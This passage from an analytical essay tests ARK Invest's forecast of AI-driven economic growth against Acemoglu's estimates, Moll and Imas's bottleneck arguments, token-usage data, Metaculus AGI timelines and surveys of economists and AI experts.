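The formula is sound for small changes, but its inputs are out of date, and the calculation leaves out new products and scientific discoveries. The 27% comes from experiments on writing and customer support with the chatbots of 2022 and 2023, and the 23% from a study of computer vision. AI has since become far more capable. In March 2025 the best models could complete software tasks that take a skilled person about an hour, with a success rate of 50%. By November 2026 the evaluator METR put the figure at up to 27 hours. Acemoglu is still not convinced that this is the right kind of progress. In *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI* (Gans 2026), a debate collected in October, he accepted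 that current models have impressive capabilities but suggested that the companies may be building "distorted intelligence rather than superintelligence".

The formula gives much larger gains with more optimistic inputs. If AI affected half of all tasks and halved their cost, TFP would rise by 25% over ten years, or 2.3% a year. The extra 4 points of annual growth that ARK expects would leave output 49% above trend after a decade. To achieve that without extra investment, AI would have to cut costs by about 70% on 70% of the economy's tasks. Even someone who thinks Acemoglu's estimate is far too low could therefore find ARK's much too high.

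### Moll and Imas on bottlenecks

The economists Ben Moll and Alex Imas take roughly that position in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (2026). They call themselves "extremely bullish on AI" and think that an explosion in its capabilities has already begun. But they consider growth above 10% in advanced economies extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years, and 4–5% a more reasonable baseline. They stress that this isn't a forecast and that the uncertainty is enormous.

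They recommend considering how large the economy would become before considering its growth rate. An economy that doubles in fifteen years grows by 4.7% a year, and one that becomes ten times as large in that time grows by 16.6% a year. Most people who find the first plausible would hesitate over the second. At ARK's 7.3%, the economy would be 2.9 times as large after fifteen years.

Moll and Imas accept that growth theory allows an explosion. In a standard textbook model, automation lets capital take the place of labour, so a shortage of workers no longer limits growth. They argue that five assumptions would all have to hold for this to happen soon:

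1. Automation spreads quickly through the whole economy. So far adoption is slow: Fortune reported that the share of American businesses paying for AI, as measured by the payments company Ramp, rose by only 0.4 points in August 2026, to 56.1%.
2. People keep spending heavily on whatever AI makes cheap.
3. Somebody buys the extra output, and companies invest to produce it. Anthropic's growth scenarios leave this problem out, because they calculate only what the economy could supply.
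4. No AI-driven cyberattack destroys much of the value created.
5. AI automates research, and technology advances explosively.

The list is probably too strict. The fifth assumption may not be necessary, because in the extreme scenario that Korinek and colleagues modelled, growth reaches 15% even though faster research contributes very little by 2030. The argument depends mostly on the first two assumptions.

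The first matters because tasks depend on one another. Suppose an economy spends 30% of its resources on tasks that AI can do and 70% on tasks that it can't, and needs both in fixed proportions. If AI makes the tasks it can do free, the people who did them can move to the others, and output rises by 43%. Getting better at the same tasks can't raise output further, because the remaining tasks limit it. The speed of automation matters as much as its eventual extent, because the same gain can be spread over more or fewer years. A 43% rise over ten years is 3.6% a year, close to what ARK expects technology to add, while the same rise over two years is about 20% a year, roughly what GATE produces at the same level of automation.

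In *AI and Our Economic Future* (2026), Jones reaches a similar conclusion using a model of such "weak links", which delay AI's effect on growth, possibly for decades, but don't prevent it. If AI eventually automates almost all of them, US growth per person could exceed 5% a year. The Epoch researchers Erdil and Besiroglu examined nine objections to explosive growth, including bottlenecks, and found that none decisively rules it out. Moll and Imas could agree with that, since they are arguing only about the next 15 years.

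The second assumption concerns the Baumol effect, or cost disease. When one part of the economy becomes much more productive, its prices fall, and a growing share of spending goes to whatever is still expensive. GDP growth is the average of each part's growth, weighted by its share of spending. If people spend 30% of their money on goods whose output grows by 20% a year and 70% on goods whose output grows by 2%, the economy grows by 7.4%. Once the fast-growing goods have become so cheap that they take only 10% of spending, the economy grows by 3.8%, even though neither part has slowed down.

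In *Structural Change within the Services Sector and the Future of Cost Disease*, Duernecker, Herrendorf and Valentinyi (2022) found that the shift towards services with low productivity growth contributed significantly to America's postwar productivity slowdown. Unlike earlier technology, AI might automate many of those services too. Moll and Imas expect spending to move to messy jobs, services that people value because another person provides them, and scarce physical inputs.

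They are arguing against people in the AI industry, including Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who has suggested growth of 10–15% a year, and his colleague Sholto Douglas, who advises planning for an economy that doubles repeatedly in the 2030s. They suspect that such people extrapolate from their own surroundings to everything else. ARK's 7.3% lies between the growth they find reasonable and the growth they reject, but it is further from their baseline than it looks, because they are writing about rich countries over 10 to 15 years, while ARK is forecasting for the whole world by 2030. If rich countries, with about 40% of world output, grew by 5% a year, the rest would have to grow by almost 9%, about twice their current rate, for the world to reach 7.3%.

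Moll has also bet money on his view. According to *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), his side wins unless American real GDP per head, in some quarter up to the end of 2033, is at least 15% above the highest level it had reached a year earlier. Measuring from the previous peak excludes rebounds from recessions. The philosopher William MacAskill and two others staked $60,000 on such growth, against $240,000 from Moll and one partner. At those odds, MacAskill's side can expect to profit if the chance of such growth is above 20%. By November the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel had joined MacAskill's side and Moll's own stake was $80,000, the economist Arnold Kling reported in EconoTimes. Moll would win if growth were 7% a year through 2033, but would lose if the 30–50% growth that Wood predicted in 2022 came in time.

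### Tokens and growth in 2026

On 29 August 2026 Wood came close to the AI insiders' position when she wrote on X that "tokens inferenced increased 25-fold in a year" and that this would probably bring annual real GDP growth close to "double digit territory". (Tokens are the fragments of text that a language model reads and writes.) She complained that many companies and ARK clients "simply do not comprehend" this. Elon Musk, who had just declared that "the AI riptide is already underway", replied, "You are right." Tiarsmith (2026) reproduced the exchange in *Elon Musk Says, "The AI Riptide Is Already Underway"* and pointed out that the 25-fold figure is ARK's own measure. Musk isn't a neutral judge, since he runs Tesla, which ARK expects to win the robotaxi market.

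Wood's claim also goes beyond ARK's published outlook for 2026, which combines productivity growth of 5–7% with labour-force growth of about 1%. Those add up to real growth of 6–8%, but ARK gives the same range for nominal growth. That leaves almost no room for inflation, which was 3.7% in America in the second quarter.

Token use is a poor guide to GDP because GDP measures value added, which is what a business sells minus what it buys from other businesses. If a law firm spends $1,000 on tokens and charges its clients the same fees as before, the AI company's sales rise by $1,000 and the law firm's value added falls by $1,000. GDP rises only if the firm does more or better work, or if the people it no longer needs produce something elsewhere.

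Falling prices shrink the figure further. ARK reports that the cost of running AI models fell by more than 90% while use soared. If prices fell as much as costs, 25 times as many tokens would bring in at most 2.5 times as much money. Suppose customers were spending 0.5% of GDP on tokens at the start. Even if every extra dollar were new value added, the result would be a one-time rise in GDP of 0.75%. In Huxiu's *AI正在重写经济增长* (2026) ("AI is rewriting economic growth"), the economist Xi Chunying draws a parallel with the fibre-optic cables of the dot-com boom, many of which lay idle for years, and with mobile data, which grew exponentially without a matching jump in GDP.

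Even in programming, the work AI does best, a large increase in activity can lead to a much smaller increase in output. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, as MIT Sloan reported in September 2026. Downloads didn't rise by as much as releases, so users may have gained even less.

GDP can also miss gains. The IMF's *AI Can Lift Global Growth* (2026) warns that the statistics may overstate AI's immediate contribution, because they count huge capital outlays, and understate the productivity gains that spread from AI. A free AI answer that saves someone an hour may not appear in GDP. But Wood's forecast is for real GDP, so benefits that GDP misses don't count towards it.

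American growth in 2026 has been respectable and well short of double digits. The figures below are annual rates, meaning what growth would be if the quarter's pace lasted a year:

| Quarter | Latest figure | First estimate |
|---|---|---|
| October–December 2025 | 0.2% | 1.4% |
| January–March 2026 | 2.5% | 2.0% |
| April–June 2026 | 2.2% | 1.5% |
| July–September 2026 | 4.3% | 3.4% |

Most of these figures come from *GDP Price Index* (2026), a page of releases from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis. Brown (2026) reported the newest figure and the revised one for late 2025 in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*. When Wood posted, the latest official growth rate was 1.5%, which critics cited against her. The bureau has since raised it to 2.2%. The economy grew by 2.3% over the four quarters. If AI-related capital spending contributed 1.39 percentage points, it accounted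 for more than half of that growth.

The third quarter looks better for ARK. Chinn (2026), in *Upward Revision in GDP, "Core GDP"*, noted that spending by American consumers and businesses, a steadier guide to demand than GDP, grew at a 5.8% rate. But GDP grew just as fast in the third quarter of 2025 and then almost stalled, and the estimates Chinn cites for the current quarter show both measures slowing to 2.9%. Strong spending also doesn't show that workers are producing more. The economist Justin Wolfers wrote in late November, in *AI Won't Fix Our Debt* (2026), that he was "still waiting for AI's productivity boom".

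## ARK's AGI dates and what forecasters expect to follow

The 2026 growth comes from AI that is not yet AGI. Wood's 2022 forecast of explosive growth depended on AGI arriving between 2028 and 2034. She gave those dates alongside a chart Winton posted in May 2022, which showed the estimated time to AGI falling by 60 to 70% in two months.

ARK drew such estimates from other people's forecasts. ARK Invest's *Big Ideas 2024* (2024) includes a later version of the chart that credits Metaculus, which combines its users' forecasts, and the 2022 chart very likely had the same source. In the later version, the expected time to AGI falls from 80 years, before OpenAI announced the language model GPT-3 in 2020, to 8 years in January 2024. ARK produced part of the curve itself by estimating the time to a demanding form of AGI from forecasts for a weaker one.

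### The forecast behind the chart

Metaculus asks when someone will devise, test and publicly announce the first general AI system. According to ARK's summary of the criteria, a single system has to pass a two-hour Turing test against judges who are trying to expose it, answer a broad set of questions on knowledge and logic, and assemble a model car from instructions. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of expert forecasts, lists four conditions, including a programming test that ARK leaves out.

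In late October 2026, the median Metaculus forecast for the arrival of AGI was November 2030, based on about 1,900 forecasters. They gave a 50% chance that it would arrive between March 2028 and October 2036, and Wood's whole range now falls within those dates. In October 2022 the median was 2040, later than Wood's forecast, and it has since moved closer to hers.

Soon after Wood gave her dates, some skilled forecasters published similar ones. In January 2023, the forecasting group Samotsvety (2023) published its members' individual estimates for an AI that could pass a demanding Turing test. One member gave a 39% chance by 2030 and 50% by 2034, the end of Wood's range. Another gave 28% by 2030 and 50% by 2039. Wood's dates were therefore aggressive in 2022 but not absurd. Critics who ridiculed her post would have been fairer if they had ridiculed only the growth forecast.

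Researchers' views have moved back and forth since. Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, recalled that many experts pushed their dates back during 2025, but a new generation of coding agents reversed the mood within months. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the AI Futures Project, a research group, moved its dates slightly earlier. The group's original model used measurements of the length of coding tasks that AI can complete to estimate when a leading AI company would rather fire its human programmers than stop using AI for coding.

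But others expect a long wait. The philosopher Toby Ord told Wiblin in July 2026 that AGI could easily be more than a decade away. In an older survey of 2,778 AI researchers, cited in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the median forecast for AI that outperforms people at every task was 2047. That standard is much higher than the one Metaculus uses, and the survey predates most of the recent progress.

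### Correcting the crowd

ARK's 2024 chart splits into two lines after January 2024. The first line is based on the assumption that the forecast is "well-tuned", so the expected wait for AGI, eight years in January 2024, shrinks by one year each year and ends in January 2032. The second is based on the assumption that forecasters will keep making the same error, so AGI will come sooner than they think.

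The chart has a logarithmic scale, so the natural way to continue the error is to let the estimate keep shrinking by the same proportion. A fall from 80 years to 8 in about 3.6 years means that the estimate halved every 13 months. At that rate it would drop below one year in the spring of 2027. Almost three years on, it is possible to check both lines:

| | Years left if the forecast is well-tuned | Years left if the error continues | Years left, Metaculus median |
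|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| February 2026 | 5.9 | 2.1 | About 7 |
| October 2026 | 5.2 | 1.3 | 4 |

The median forecast has stayed much closer to the well-tuned line than to the continuing-error line. In February 2026 the median date for AGI was 2033, according to 80,000 Hours, slightly later than forecasters had expected two years before. In the same review, the 2020 median is 50 years away rather than 80. Starting from 50 makes little difference, because the continuing-error line would still have reached 1.9 years by October 2026.

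Correcting for past error is reasonable in principle. Estimates fell repeatedly between 2020 and early 2024, and anyone who bet in 2022 on further falls would have been right. But forecasters who know they will lower their estimate next year should lower it now, and Metaculus' users can see their own record as well as ARK can. The falls also had largely one cause, the unexpected success of large language models, so they are closer to a single surprise than to a series of independent mistakes.

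Metaculus' users have also forecast AGI too early. Leong's *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10* (2023) reported that in March 2023 they expected "weak" AGI, which has to pass an easier set of tests, in a little over two years. That date passed in 2025, and the median forecast is now September 2027. Shorter-term forecasts have shown less bias. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that median forecasts for benchmarks related to AI research were mostly accurate.

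Wiblin gives an example of how badly extending a steep trend can mislead. If Anthropic's revenue had kept growing as fast as it did in early 2026, it would equal current world GDP in early 2028, which nobody expects. Extending a steep fall in the estimated time to AGI is no safer, especially when the data are opinions.

A simpler problem with using the chart as evidence is that someone who already follows Metaculus learns nothing new from a graph of its forecasts. If ARK and Metaculus both give a date of about 2030, that counts as one forecast, plus ARK's guess about how wrong it is.

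### Doubts about the question

Metaculus' question is precise enough for forecasts to be scored, but it may not measure what matters for the economy. An AI that could do all office work would fail the test if it couldn't build the model car, and one that passed might still be too unreliable or expensive for most jobs. The question also requires a public announcement, so a laboratory could have such a system for some time before the question resolved.

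On the EA Forum, *On January 1, 2030, there will be no AGI* objects more broadly that even a perfect score on a benchmark wouldn't show that a system is AGI. The post compares such tests to measuring happiness by counting smiles, and considers a bad measure worse than none. Its example of slow progress was ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles on which OpenAI's GPT models had barely improved. That example is now outdated, because Metaculus users expect the best score before 2027 to be about 96.5%. But such a rapid rise, without general agreement that AGI has arrived, tends to support the post's main point.

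Others on the forum think Metaculus' long-range AI forecasts are little better than chance. Few such questions have resolved, so this is hard to settle. The forecasts are still useful as a record of what informed people believe, but ARK can't get more than that from them.

### What Metaculus expects after AGI

Wood's growth forecast also depends on how much AGI would raise output, which is the subject of another Metaculus question. The median forecast is that the world economy will be growing 7.4% a year five years after AGI, with an interquartile range of 3.4% to 11.6%. That median is almost identical to ARK's figure, but the timing differs. If AGI arrives in November 2030, growth would reach that level five years later, in late 2035. ARK expects it by 2030, before the forecasters it cites expect AGI.

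The 30 to 50% growth in Wood's 2022 post is far outside the middle half of forecasts. It was less of an outlier in June 2025, when the same Metaculus question, *Five years after AGI* (2024), had a median of 9.4% and an upper quartile of 23.3%. Since then, forecasters have come to expect AGI sooner but less growth after it.

Only 35 people have answered this question, so a few of them can move the median. Their answers also conflict with those to an older Metaculus question, *How many years before (or after) AGI is developed* (2021), which asks when world GDP will first grow by 25% in a year. In January 2025, the median answer to the older question was about four years after AGI. If growth reached 25% after four years, it could hardly slow to 7 or 9% after five unless the boom was extremely short. Different groups of people answered the two questions, and apparently nobody reconciled their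 answers.

Metaculus users also expect only about 40% of American adults to be employed five years after AGI, compared with about 60% now. This fits poorly with ARK's household-robot example, which relies on homeowners doing extra paid work.

### What economists and AI experts expect

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, published in March 2026, asked much larger questions and required respondents to explain their answers. It surveyed 69 economists, 27 employees of AI companies, 25 AI policy researchers, 38 "superforecasters" with a record of accurate predictions, and 401 members of the public. The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and took about eight hours to complete. The researchers paid the experts by the hour and offered prizes for the best explanations.

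Respondents forecast the American economy as they actually expected it to develop, and then under three assumptions about what AI would be able to do by 2030:

- **Slow progress:** AI can handle half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day, and robots can unload dishwashers in some homes.
- **Moderate progress:** AI can do almost all programming jobs that take five days, and robotaxis can drive anywhere people can.
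- **Rapid progress:** AI surpasses people in most mental and physical tasks, and robots can help in any home or factory in the world.

The average economist gave these scenarios a 39%, 47% and 14% chance. The scenarios describe what AI could do as cheaply and reliably as people, but don't specify how widely people would use it. The table shows median forecasts of average annual growth and groups policy researchers and employees of AI companies together as AI experts. The 90th percentile is the rate that respondents gave growth a 10% chance of exceeding.

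| | Economists | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025–2029, actual expectation | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| 2025–2029, rapid progress | 3.3% | 3.7% | 3.7% |
| 90th percentile | 5.5% | 6.5% | 6.0% |
| 2045–2049, rapid progress | 3.5% | 5.3% | 4.0% |
| 90th percentile | 7.0% | 9.3% | 7.0% |

ARK's 7.3% is a figure for world growth, so it has to be converted to an American equivalent. The American economy has recently grown by about 2.4% a year. If world growth climbs evenly to ARK's figure in 2030, as Wood suggests, technology adds an average of about 2.5 points to annual growth over the five years. Adding the same amount to American growth gives about 5%. If world growth instead averages more than 7%, as Winton reads the forecast, the American equivalent is about 6.5%.

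Wood's version of ARK's forecast falls in the upper part of the economists' range for rapid progress, while Winton's is above their 90th percentile and level with the AI experts' 90th percentile. Both versions exceed 4%, the economists' 90th percentile without assuming rapid progress. ARK's forecast is therefore optimistic even for a scenario that economists consider unlikely. It would be less unusual among the AI experts' forecasts for two decades later.

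Economists justified their caution by noting that electricity, cars and personal computers took decades to raise productivity. They also cited an ageing population, trade wars, and shortages of power and chips. Respondents with the highest forecasts mostly counted on scientific breakthroughs, according to the summary accompanying *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*. ARK relies more on investment and robots.

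The survey has weaknesses that may have kept its forecasts low. Only a small share of the 4,866 experts invited took part, and the survey prominently displayed past growth rates, which may have anchored people to them. The forecasts also predate most of this year's progress. Wiblin noted that by July the best models often completed programming tasks that would take a person 12 to 24 hours, so the programming part of the slow scenario had nearly been met four years early.

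Yet faster AI progress may not change the economic forecasts much. A separate panel in February 2026 gave rapid progress a higher probability, but its growth forecasts were almost the same. The May 2026 version of *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* still gives the 2.5% median. No group expected growth near 30%, even if AI progress was rapid.

### Whether the disagreement is about AI or economics

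In *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (2025), the economist Tom Cunningham collected 14 estimates of how much AI could add to annual growth. Twelve are 2.8 percentage points or less, beginning with Acemoglu's 0.07. The other two are 18 points, from a model by Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, and 30 points, from GATE. The November 2025 draft doesn't include ARK's forecast of 4 extra points, which would have been the only estimate between 2.8 and 18.

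A chart by Cunningham divides forecasters into "AI Insiders" and "Economists and Institutionalists". Asterisk's *Why can't technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) reports that almost all economists expect an effect below 3% a year, while insiders expect much more, possibly 30%. Cunningham concluded that the two camps disagree mainly about how capable AI will become, and much less about how quickly companies will adopt it or how well it can replace people.

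The 2026 survey tested this by dividing up the variation in economists' forecasts for 2030. About 84% was uncertainty within each economist's own forecast. Another 16% came from disagreement about growth for the same level of AI progress, and only 0.3% came from disagreement about how fast AI would progress.

A rough calculation shows why that share is so small. A quarter of economists gave rapid progress a chance of 6.7% or less, and another quarter gave it 20% or more. Rapid progress adds about 1 percentage point to their growth forecasts, so the gap of roughly 13 points between those probabilities changes expected growth by only about 0.13 points. Their forecasts of growth under rapid progress varied much more, with the middle half running from 2.9% to 4.5%.

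But the result depends on economists' belief that even rapid progress adds only about a percentage point to growth. If rapid progress raised growth to 20%, as in GATE's more dramatic results, the same difference in probability would change expected growth by more than 2 points. The survey's researchers also acknowledge that it didn't reach the people with the most extreme views. Its AI experts gave moderate or rapid progress a 62% chance, almost the same as the economists' 61%. Cunningham may therefore be right about the leaders of AI companies, even if economists disagree among themselves mainly about economics.

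ARK's 7% forecast fits the survey's explanation better than it fits Cunningham's. Early versions of the forecast didn't depend on AGI, so an economist could accept ARK's view of the technology and still reject the growth figure. Moll and Imas take much the same position towards the AI industry. Wood's 2022 forecast did depend on AGI, so it fits Cunningham's explanation better. Even so, an economist could accept her dates for AGI and still doubt that the growth she forecast would follow.

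More debate might not resolve the remaining disagreement. In a 2022 tournament that an Asterisk essay describes, superforecasters gave a median chance of 5% that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in any year before 2100, while AI experts gave 25%. After reading each other's arguments, the superforecasters lowered their estimate to 2.5% and the AI experts kept theirs at 25%. In a follow-up, 22 people each spent 20 to 80 hours on the other side's case about AI, and their views still didn't converge. According to the essay, the arguments on both sides are weak, so people fall back on what they believed before. Wood's forecast of 30 to 50% growth by 2034 is at least double the tournament's 15% threshold, and its date is 66 years earlier.
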